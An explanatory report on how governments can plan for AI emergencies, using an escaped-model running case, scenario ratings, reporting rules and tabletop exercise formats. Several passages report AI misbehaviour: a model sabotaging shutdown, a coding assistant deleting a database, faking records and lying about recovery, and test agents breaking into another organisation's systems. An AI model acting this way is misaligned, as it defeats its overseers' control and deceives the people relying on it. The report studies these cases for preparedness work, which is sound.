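| Convene agencies and companies | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Cut off rented computers | 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | – | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Shut down a region's internet | 0, 2, 3 | – | – | 0, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |

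Convening people has a no-regret score of 4 because it is at least partly effective and does little harm in the first four scenarios. In the fifth, its effect is negligible. Cutting off computers scores 3 because it meets the same two conditions in both escape scenarios and the attack on banks. An internet shutdown scores 0 because it does severe harm in every scenario where it applies.

The insurance rule changes the order. Cutting off computers scores 2 because it is necessary and effective in both escapes, which are severe enough to count. Convening people scores 1, for the pathogen. The internet shutdown also scores 1, for the self-improving model, because the insurance formula leaves out externalities (X). A government that used the formula without considering externalities could invest in a response about as harmful as many of the emergencies.

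The reported results use a stricter version of the insurance rule that counts only threats to human survival (S = 3). Under this version, the score for convening people falls to 0, and the other two capabilities score 1 each.

Both formulas give every scenario the same weight, which avoids forecasting but is still a choice. If planners weight the scenarios by likelihood instead, the no-regret rule ranks cutting off computers above convening people if they consider the self-improving model scenario more likely than the stolen-weights and pathogen scenarios combined. A minister with one budget for both capabilities will want to know whether it is, so someone will have to estimate those likelihoods.

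The name "no-regret" is also too strong, because the rule accepts significant externalities. A government could follow it and still cut off thousands of innocent customers along with the escaped model.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves and have so far covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. They ran out of time to rate all 65 capabilities against the 28 scenarios, which would mean filling 1,820 cells with up to five judgements each. They say they do not hold strongly to the results.

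Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. The authors suggest that, if this result holds, a government could start on coordination before it has settled how much risk it accepts. However, some of the agreement comes from the rules themselves, because four of the five require an effectiveness of at least 2. The fifth counts only capabilities that decide the outcome, and the ranking did not hold under it. Mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed models ranked first with 32 per cent.

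In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If they are right, a government with half of the capabilities it needs may be hardly better off than one with none, and acquiring them one at a time would bring little benefit until the last was in place. An error here would have serious consequences, and the conclusion rests on a few people's judgement about events that have never happened.

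The pilot's raters also found a need that a government could not meet without preparation in 62 per cent of the cells for loss of control, compared with 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The last two figures are probably lower because governments already have public health agencies and cyber defence teams. This comparison is more believable than the exact ranking because it fits what is known about existing institutions.

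In one scenario, about winning a race to artificial general intelligence, no capability was indispensable. The paper suggests that either its list of capabilities has a gap or an emergency response can't solve the problem. A foresight office would benefit from looking for such cases early, because it could otherwise spend months on a playbook for a problem that needs a treaty or a law.

Even a complete matrix would show only what governments need, not what any one of them has or when to act.

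### Whole futures: the British and Canadian sets

Another kind of scenario describes how the world might look in several years rather than how a single emergency unfolds over a few days. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five such scenarios to help them test their assumptions and look for policies that would work in all five. They range from slow progress with less disruption than people expected to a take-off with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

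The office updated its 2023 scenarios, which had names such as "AI 'Wild West'" and "AI Disappoints", because AI and geopolitics had changed so much. The office says the old scenarios were in regular demand across government, in a passage reprinted in The Living Library's *AI Scenarios 2030*. A complete revision after about three years is a better record than that of the American planning scenarios, though AI may well need a shorter interval.

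A tax official can use these futures to ask whether there would still be enough revenue after large job losses. They are less useful to a duty officer, because they don't specify who has to do what. Mengesha and colleagues make this criticism, but they also used the five futures to check their own crises, and found that every crisis was possible in at least two. Most did not fit the slowest future, "Slow Burn", so an official who is confident of slow progress has some reason to spend less on preparing for those crises.

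Canada held a smaller, bolder exercise on 26 March 2025, when the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, ran a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the method and results.

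The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. They chose five outcomes for 2030:

- AI stalls at about its present level but becomes easier to control.
- Advanced AI stays mostly under its users' control, while society becomes fragile.
- Two or more actors have superintelligent AI that they can control.
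- A single actor has it.
- Superintelligent AI escapes everyone's control.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that they chose their five scenarios to highlight neglected dangers, and they acknowledge that some may look unlikely. This choice strongly affects the conclusions. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, and the suggested response to all three is international cooperation, which helps explain why the report emphasizes cooperation so heavily, including a halt to superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. A set with one such scenario and four kinds of ordinary failure would probably have led to more advice about regulators and power grids.

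The Canadian workshop served its purpose if it got intelligence officials to think seriously about futures they had ignored, but it did not produce a list of capabilities. To get one, a planner would have to write a crisis set in a future such as the third, for instance one state sabotaging another's data centre, and then ask who would have to respond.

### Signposts

Scenario sets go out of date, so planners need signposts that show when to review them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has drawn up a list of warning signs for loss of control that could supply some of these signposts. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) bases the list on a method that American intelligence analysts developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack.

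The method distinguishes indicators, which are things analysts decide in advance to watch for, from indications, which are evidence that those things have happened. The paper's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

Resistance to shutdown, for example, is a form of self-preservation. The paper cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. As an example of deception, it describes a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, created more than 4,000 false user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data.

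The authors also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 adds a consistent pattern across several products. Level 4 means widespread incidents, measurable harm or several indicators in one case. At level 5, people have lost control and their countermeasures don't work.

The paper reports that all seven indicators had already appeared somewhere by February 2026, so planners learn little from one more example and have to rely on the levels. The levels are hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents that broke in were under test at OpenAI, which might suggest level 1. But level 4 also covers systems that operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms, which might fit the same attack. If two careful officials can rate the same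 event as a 1 and a 4, they will argue about the level when they should be responding to the event.

A more useful signpost describes a specific event and attaches a task to it. Here is an invented example: "A developer confirms that a model under test has entered another organisation's systems without instructions. Within seven days, the foresight office reviews its escape scenarios and the agencies check their weekend contacts." Officials can apply this signpost without deciding whether the model was scheming. The summer's incidents would have triggered it more than once, and after the second time the office should probably have asked for something stronger than a review.

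A signpost works only once someone sees the event. In the Medicare case, a government relying on this signpost would have lost the 29 days that OpenAI took to report the intrusion. Because AI systems may act faster than people can respond, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn, the signpost for a very fast failure has to come well before the emergency.

### Whether vivid scenarios mislead

Scenarios of any kind can seriously mislead, because people tend to judge a detailed story as more likely than a vague one, although adding details cannot make a story more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In one of their studies, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and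 that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every case that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one.

The running case has the same structure. Suppose a model has escaped, and each of three further details has an even chance, given the ones before it: an engineer notices the traffic, a provider traces the copy to a false account, and a second provider abroad reports another copy. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. Most readers will still find the full story more convincing than the statement alone that a model escaped.

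Simply adding more scenarios doesn't help. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert judgement, asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios about questions such as the possible break-up of Canada. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they then gave the alternative outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. The more open-minded experts, who normally forecast better, were more easily misled, so scenario work may most affect the officials who enjoy it.

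The usual reply is that a scenario is not a forecast. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider "What if they occurred?" Mengesha and colleagues go further and leave likelihood out of their formulas, which in principle answers the objection because an inflated probability cannot distort the results. But officials who read a frightening scenario may still be influenced by it when they decide a budget days later.

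Detail is also necessary. A planner who writes only that "a model escapes" will never discover that the duty officer has no weekend number for the cloud provider. People make the opposite mistake too, and ignore dangers they cannot picture. Before 2020, British officials had few vivid coronavirus scenarios.

The bias is therefore a reason to keep the two jobs apart. A foresight office can collect estimates of likelihood before anyone reads the scenarios, preferably from people who didn't help write them, and check that the figures for alternative outcomes total no more than 100 per cent. It can print the estimate on the scenario's first page, with a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. The story will be just as vivid, but a minister who wants to spend money on it will also have an estimate of its likelihood to consider.

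## What a response plan for an AI emergency contains

Suppose officials play through the escaped-model case before anyone has written a plan for it. The FBI and CISA each assume they lead, and nobody knows who may call the cloud provider. It is useful to discover this confusion, but the organisers can't say whether the government is ready because they have no standard to judge the players by. If the group takes 40 minutes to agree that the FBI should call, the organisers can't tell whether that was quick or far too slow. Had a plan required CISA's duty officer to call within 30 minutes, an evaluator could have recorded a failure and someone could have fixed the cause.

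*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at RAND, an American research institute, about a robot insurgency. Participants wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis hit, along with faster technical analysis and sturdier infrastructure.

A full plan covers detection and notification, severity levels, a lead agency, legal authority, containment, recovery, public communication and contact with other states.

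### Detection and notification

RAND also published the most direct study of planning for loss of control, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and nobody may be monitoring modified copies of an open model. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that governments track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm.

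Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, explain why voluntary reporting is unreliable. Developers see the early signs of most AI incidents but have the least institutional incentive to report them, while the people who could judge the harm can't see what caused it. Rules that apply only after harm is confirmed make this worse, because a developer that detects the theft of its model weights can't confirm what the thief does with them.

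Some laws and codes now set deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
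| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, which is voluntary | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |

In the running case, the company suspects at noon on Saturday that a copy is missing, and a provider traces it on Sunday. California's 24-hour rule might not apply, because nobody is in obvious physical danger. A 72-hour limit that starts when the company first suspects the loss would run out at noon on Tuesday, two days after the provider found the copy. Under both state laws, the company would report to a state government, which would then have to pass the report to the federal government.

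*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a federal version. Developers would prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. If an incident occurred, they would have 24 hours to notify a government agency so that the agency could coordinate containment. The agency would then help revise the developer's safety and security procedures.

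China's national emergency plan of February 2025, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed, is stricter. It requires officials to immediately report any event that could grow into one of the two most serious levels, whatever its current level. This rule suits an escaped AI model, since most of the harm would come later. The plan also forbids officials to delay, falsify or conceal reports, presumably because some officials have done so.

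### Severity levels

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Gomez and colleagues propose thresholds for one such decision, whether to take an incident beyond national handling. They considered 27 possible criteria, kept eight and arranged them as a flowchart.

The user first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope. Some incidents then go straight to escalation. For the rest, the user looks for a pattern of related incidents and rates the harm so far. If the harm is below the threshold, the user asks whether the incident is spreading across borders and whether it could cause irreversible damage in other countries. The result is escalation, an alert that offers information or help, or no action.

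Examples of immediate triggers are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of the weights of a model that would make serious misuse much easier, and an AI system evading its developer's control, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

The flowchart has no step for deciding whether anyone intended the incident, because officials can rarely tell at that stage. The international health rules likewise cover both natural and deliberate outbreaks. This approach is more practical during the first weekend than the American definition of a control incident, which depends on whether an outsider planted the instruction.

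Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, including an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. Two led to alerts, one of them for an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens. Three led to no action, including an alleged ricin plot in India, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Taking no action on the plot did little harm because the police had already stopped it, but in a live case, waiting for proof that AI was involved could delay the response as much as waiting for proof of harm.

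The researchers applied the criteria themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They suggest tabletop exercises with a wider group as the next test.

A threshold for single incidents also misses harm that accumulates. Thousands of unconnected people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, but no single image would have alarmed an emergency office. The framework therefore groups smaller incidents that share a cause and fall within a set period. This requires data from several developers, who don't currently pool it.

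### The lead agency and its legal powers

The choice of lead agency depends on what kind of emergency officials think they have. *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, describes this problem in Australia. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 places AI incidents in the existing crisis framework, which assigns a leader to each hazard. The hazard closest to an AI incident is a cyber incident, which affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The cybersecurity minister leads the response to cyber incidents.

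Grundy and Sadler argue that if a chatbot coached someone through making a biological weapon, treating it as a cyber incident would bring in the wrong people with the wrong procedures. They want an explicit AI category, a dedicated plan, and meetings with developers, data centre operators and safety experts before a crisis. They also want the law on critical infrastructure to cover providers of high-end AI computing.

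The argument is persuasive for biological weapons but less so for the Medicare breach, because the existing definition already counts that breach as a cyber incident. A new category would have helped there only if its procedure told officials whom to call.

Whoever leads the response needs the power to act. Britain's most developed proposal comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank that published *Preparing for AI security incidents* on 25 September 2025. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker's law firm summary, covers its recommendations on emergency powers, incident reporting and a strategy for AI security. According to TIME, the think tank warned that the government lacked the powers it would need if AI helped to cause a terrorist attack or disrupt critical infrastructure. It wants officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information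 and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

The power to demand information would help in almost any scenario. Restricting public access works only while the company controls the model, so it would not stop a copy running on rented servers. Britain would need a power over the cloud provider to stop that copy. Ministers might try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is not enough. They would find it hard to show at short notice that a suspected copy meets that test, and using the Act would be harder still if nobody had drafted the regulations in advance.

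Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* gives a historical reason to settle emergency powers before writing the plan. Britain's 1939 War Book, which set out what each department had to do when war came, could not have been designed or carried out without existing emergency powers. It also built on a series of War Books going back to 1911.

### Containment and recovery

Grundy and Sadler list options for containment: restricting access to a model, changing its settings, pausing or rolling back a service, isolating the affected systems, and working with computing providers. A plan should name who can authorise each option and what else would stop working. If hospitals use the same cloud region as the escaped model, whoever orders a shutdown should know that first. Officials are also more likely to approve a drastic step if they have good reason to think essential services can survive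 it.

AI agents can act too fast for a committee that meets twice a day to approve each response. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, says OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, which is about four a minute over three full days. Gomez and colleagues point to the 2010 stock market crash, when trading algorithms erased nearly $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes before prices recovered. Regulators responded with automatic trading halts. A provider could similarly agree in advance to freeze an account on certain evidence and have people review the decision afterwards, though this would sometimes freeze an innocent customer's account.

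Somani and colleagues warn that even fast containment may fail if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone detects it, and that ordinary defences such as firewalls may not be enough. They want developers to prepare rapid, flexible measures and researchers to study new ones.

Recovery begins when officials decide that the emergency is over. Under China's plan, whoever starts a response also ends it. But in the running case, nobody can prove that no third copy of the model exists. A plan could require a set period, such as 30 days, without any trace of the model at the main cloud providers before officials stand down. The length is arbitrary, but without a set period the response may end because people are tired. Officials then have to investigate, restore services and decide who compensates the customers they cut off by mistake. China's plan provides compensation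 for property that the state requisitions and then damages or loses.

### Telling the public and other governments

China's plan normally requires a first press conference within 24 hours. In the running case, if the 24 hours started at noon on Saturday, officials would have to hold it by noon on Sunday, perhaps just before the second provider reports its copy. They could still say what they know, what they don't know and when they will speak again. A plan can include wording for that statement.

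Think Digital Partners reported on British proposals on disinformation, in which researchers suggested using chatbots to spread authoritative information during a crisis and showing prominent warnings when users ask about unfolding events. This could work after a terrorist attack, but if an AI model had escaped, a government could hardly rely on the chatbot of the company that developed it.

Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for involving other states: each regulator may see only part of the incident, the one that sees it may lack the power to act, and events may move faster than diplomacy. All three apply in the running case because the second provider is abroad. Chatham House suggests drafting crisis agreements now and leaving disputes over enforcement, cost and sovereignty until governments bring the agreements into force. It also proposes that the UN's office for digital and emerging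 technologies write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Postponing the disputes would make the agreements easier to draft but leave open who can order a foreign provider to act. A shared list of duty officers would be a modest start that doesn't need a treaty.

### What governments have written down

Grundy and Sadler call China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Its 2025 plan mentions AI security once, at the end of a long list of things for officials to monitor, which also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial movements. The plan's separate list of emergency types leaves out AI security, so Grundy and Sadler overstate the Chinese text when they describe it as listing AI security alongside earthquakes as a potential national disaster. The emergency types do include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, and the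 office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission coordinates the response to them. That office would probably take charge of an escaped model too, but the plan doesn't assign it the job.

China's general emergency plan replaced one from 2005, according to Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. The standards body TC260 gave more detail in its September 2025 guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines follow the Emergency Response Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024), which divides the handling of emergencies into prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The law also grades most emergencies on four levels, from ordinary to especially serious.

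The TC260 guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, such as harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), severity depends partly on the importance of the affected service and data and on business losses. An unreleased model that has quietly copied itself has no customers and may have caused no losses, so it could at first receive a low rating on both measures. Zhang and colleagues also find that Chinese AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

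China is also taking its approach abroad through the ITU, the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards. In August 2026 China's industry ministry was among the sources of a revised draft on managing security incidents in generative AI services, the ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026).

The United States has many parts of a plan in separate documents. The October 2026 practices cover how developers should prepare and respond, a 2016 directive divides the work of responding to a cyberattack, and state laws set reporting deadlines. No public federal document combines these into a sequence of steps for an AI emergency, with a named lead and a legal power for each step.

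### The escaped model under American law

The following table follows the running case through the main steps. It is an interpretation of general legal principles and the measures already described, and a government lawyer might well disagree with parts of it.

| Step | US authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells the federal government | Mostly missing | The federal practices on AI incidents are voluntary, and the state deadlines don't fit the case well |
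| Someone takes the lead | Disputed | Presidential Policy Directive 41 (2016) splits cyber incidents between the Justice Department and Homeland Security, while the temporary Super Intelligence Force leads on AI |
| The provider closes the false account | Clear, if the provider agrees | Its contract with the customer will normally allow this |
| The FBI seizes the copy with a warrant | Clear for a theft, disputed for an escape | A warrant depends on evidence of a crime, and it is uncertain who commits one when a model leaves by itself |
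| Officials order an unwilling provider to cut off the servers at once | Disputed or missing | The main economic emergency law, from 1977, requires a threat that comes largely from abroad |
| Officials order the developer to stop running the original model | Missing | The practices recommend a way to stop agents but don't compel its use |
| A provider abroad shuts down the second copy | Missing | American officials can ask, but the host country decides |
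| The White House informs the public | Clear | This needs no special power |

The government can do a lot if everyone cooperates. The company calls, the first provider closes the account, and the State Department persuades the other country to help. In that case, the plan mostly needs names, phone numbers and an agreed order of calls. The gaps matter when someone refuses, or when the company's lawyers want to wait for a full report of what happened.

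The warrant may have a precedent in an FBI operation that the Justice Department announced in April 2021. A court had allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of American computers without first notifying their owners. But that operation followed a hacking campaign by people, and a judge might hesitate if the only suspect is an AI model. Prosecutors could draft a sample warrant application now to see which arguments look weak.

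Congress could fill the larger gaps. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a low perceived chance that the federal government will adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years. The incidents of 2026 may have raised that chance, but planners should have a fallback in case Congress doesn't act. They could ask the main cloud providers to sign agreements on emergency cut-offs, with payment for customers who lose service by mistake. The agreements would not bind providers that refuse to sign, but officials would know before an emergency which providers had refused.

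### Whether a detailed plan helps with an unfamiliar event

Critics of detailed plans can point again to Britain's influenza preparations. A plan for the wrong emergency can even do harm. If a model stayed inside the company and sabotaged its research, officials following a playbook for an escaped model might spend the first day looking for a copy that did not exist.

Much of a response plan still applies when an emergency differs from the one it was written for. Whether or not the model has escaped from the company, someone has to take the company's call, get information from it, decide who leads the response and tell the public. China's general plan follows this principle by setting out roles and rules for all emergencies and leaving the details to specialised plans. It also directs officials to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that seemed unlikely.

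Legal powers are harder than roles to reuse from one kind of emergency to another, because legislators usually define them narrowly, often for good reasons. For example, a power to restrict public access to a model doesn't help when the model is used only inside the company that developed it. Laws could describe what officials may do, such as demand information or suspend a computing service for 72 hours, without specifying how the emergency began. Such broad powers are easier to abuse, especially when officials are the ones misusing AI, so they need short time limits and quick court review.

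The technical steps are likely to go out of date first. Planners can keep them in an annex that engineers revise every few months, so that a new kind of model doesn't require a new plan.

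## How tabletop exercises with officials and legislators are run

A government can test a written plan in a tabletop exercise. Suppose the deputy national security adviser asks a foresight office whether federal agencies could get an escaped AI model off rented servers over a weekend. The office has two months to prepare the exercise, and the officials it wants to invite can spare one afternoon.

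### From the request to the written report

The staff begin by turning the question into objectives the players could fail to meet. "Raise awareness of AI risk" is a useless objective because almost any meeting would achieve it. A better one is "Within 30 minutes of the company's call, the players agree who leads and who rings the cloud provider". Two or three objectives like this are enough for an afternoon.

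The scenario writers work backwards from the exercise's objectives. If they want to test legal powers, the cloud provider in the scenario has to refuse to help, because players who get voluntary cooperation don't need to look up the law. The writers also ask an AI engineer to check the draft, since players who spot a technical mistake may spend the next half hour arguing about it.

The office then assigns roles. Players make the decisions, a facilitator runs the discussion, and experts brief the players on what has happened. Evaluators compare the players' actions with the objectives, notetakers record the discussion, and observers watch without speaking. For this exercise the office would want players from the FBI, CISA, the State Department and the White House, along with people who can speak for the AI company and the cloud provider.

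Players receive a briefing pack. Many American organisers use templates that follow FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). One such template, the *Situation Manual* from Missouri's State Emergency Management Agency, divides the scenario into modules and sets ground rules. The rules are that players accept the scenario as plausible, everyone gets information at the same time, and proposing solutions matters more than listing problems. The rule about information is unrealistic for a scenario in which an AI model escapes, because the company would know before the government did. Organisers could instead give the company's player a private note at the start.

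Facilitators get a longer document that includes the surprises. The State of Oregon's *TTX Facilitator Handbook Template* warns them not to show it to anyone outside the planning team. *The Executive Team*, opanalytics.ca's guide to seminar war games, suggests a rehearsal at the venue for groups of more than about 20 players, partly to check that a small group could work on a problem in a side room.

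A two-hour session on the escaped model might look like this:

| Time | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | Opening | The facilitator explains the rules and the roles |
| 2.10 | First briefing | It is Saturday noon, and the company reports that a copy of its model's weights is probably missing |
| 2.20 | Turn 1 | Players decide who leads and what to ask the company for. Inject at 2.35: the company's lawyers want a promise of confidentiality before they share any logs |
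| 2.50 | Second briefing | It is Sunday afternoon. A provider has traced the copy but refuses to cut off the customer without a court order |
| 3.00 | Turn 2 | Players decide which legal powers to use. Inject at 3.15: a provider abroad reports a second copy |
| 3.30 | Look back | Players say what they wish someone had done six months earlier |
| 3.45 | Debrief | Players and evaluators compare impressions |

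A turn is a period of discussion about one moment in the story, and the clock jumps forward between turns. During a turn, organisers introduce injects, which are new developments for the group to respond to. They usually need a few spare ones for groups that agree within five minutes. Slower groups may still be arguing about the first briefing when the second is due.

The facilitator has to keep the discussion moving without supplying the answers. In the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, the facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting and can demand a recommendation for the president while staying in character. But players may treat the facilitator's passing remarks as the boss's opinion. The facilitator also has to bring in quieter people, because a junior lawyer who knows that the proposed order is illegal may still wait for a deputy secretary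 to finish talking.

RAND's notetakers record the issues that players struggle with and the capabilities and playbooks they want, including ones that the discussion only implies. Including the implied ones is sensible because officials rarely say outright that their agency has no playbook, but two notetakers may disagree about what someone implied. Times are easier to check, so a note such as "agreed on a lead agency at 2.47" is less open to dispute than "slow to agree".

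The debrief follows immediately, while players still remember why they acted as they did. They also fill in feedback forms, which Missouri SEMA combines with the evaluators' guides and the facilitator's notes to write the after-action report. A short "quick look" report can go out within days, but opanalytics.ca warns against using it to commit irrevocably to a contentious result. The full notes might show, for instance, that the plan was sound and a player had misread it.

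The written report compares what happened against each objective and lists the corrective actions. How soon it is needed depends on its purpose. Smith and colleagues published their research report in October 2025, months after the first of their four sessions in the spring. But if an exercise shows that an agency has no weekend phone number for a cloud provider, the agency should hear about it the following week.

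### RAND's "Day After" format

The look back at 3.30 comes from a format RAND used for nuclear crises. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Groups of 6 to 12 people acted as the president's advisers, in the kind of meeting senior officials hold just before the National Security Council sees the president.

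The groups worked through three steps and wrote the president a decision memo at each one:

1. "The Day Of": a critical change in the nuclear situation, such as a state threatening to use its weapons.
2. "The Day After": someone has used a nuclear weapon.
3. "The Day Before": the players go back months or years and ask which policies would have made the crisis less likely or less damaging.

In this order, the players discuss prevention last, just after finding out what they lack. Officials who have spent an hour needing a legal power they didn't have will probably take more interest in a bill that creates it. They may also focus too much on preventing that particular crisis.

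RAND's researchers chose the Day After exercise over several other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. Questionnaire answers would have depended too much on the wording, and reporting them as percentages would have made them look more precise than they were. The team also rejected a game with two opposing sides, because each game might unfold differently, making the players' strategies hard to compare. In a Day After exercise, every group faces the same second crisis whatever it decided in the first. This lets the researchers compare groups, but it also means the players never learn whether their decisions would have worked.

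More than 200 people took part in the nuclear exercises, including military officers, defence consultants and a few journalists. Twenty came from Capitol Hill. All of them attended the first series, about the break-up of the Soviet Union, but no more than five attended any later series. Overall attendance also fell, though less steeply.

RAND soon applied the format to cyberattacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise set during a conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. The players were senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. They widely agreed that the government first needed to put someone in charge, based in the Executive Office of the President. The organisers revised the exercise as they went along, which improved the material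 but made it harder to tell whether two groups disagreed because the participants differed or because the exercise had changed.

The AI version is shorter. According to Smith and colleagues, it takes two hours, involves 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many busy people. It is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology have otherwise hardly changed. At the start of the robot insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody can trace it. A week later in the story, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out.

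At the end, the facilitator asks the players how they now judge their early decisions, but only some sessions also discuss the period before the crisis. Skipping that discussion saves perhaps 15 minutes, but a government that still has months to prepare then misses the part of the exercise most likely to help it decide what to do.

### Three European cabinets and a model called FlowGPT

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. The organisers based the exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, which gave them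 a published source to cite if an official dismissed the scenario as science fiction.

In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Its developer, also fictional, is a national company that the government has publicly backed and funded. The cabinet is embarrassed, but it has some leverage because it knows who controls the model and provides part of the company's funding. It can press the developer to restrict access if ministers are willing to admit a failure of governance and accept the consequences of turning against a company they promoted.

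In the second turn, the cabinet loses that leverage because a competitor releases an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with the same abilities as FlowGPT and few safeguards. Even if the cabinet persuades FlowGPT's developer to shut the model down, criminals can switch to the new one, and nobody can easily monitor them or add safeguards to their copies. Ministers can still protect likely targets, warn people and work with allies. The format fixes the second turn in advance, so teams got the same bad news however well they had handled FlowGPT.

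The officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and nobody had agreed in advance how many, or how fast, would amount to a national emergency. They spent time debating this when they could have been responding. According to Shamir and colleagues, the participants' priorities included agreeing on escalation thresholds beforehand.

The officials also could not judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, because the government had no trustworthy way to test the model and depended on what the developer chose to disclose. The developer had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring. The officials wanted independent technical experts, and they saw public funding and government contracts as ways to get more information from companies. When they turned to defence, they could not decide what to protect first because national agencies had no baseline assessment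 of how exposed critical infrastructure was.

When discussing cooperation with allies, participants also disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only within a small trusted group or more widely, even with possible adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Participants were more certain about public communication, and found specific, practical information for the people most at risk more useful than general warnings or silence.

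Some of these findings follow directly from the scenario. Officials who can get information only from a developer with a stake in the answer will naturally ask for independent testers. The players' argument about whether the situation was a crisis is more informative, because they could have settled it quickly if they had known of a suitable existing national procedure.

### Exercises about calls and contacts

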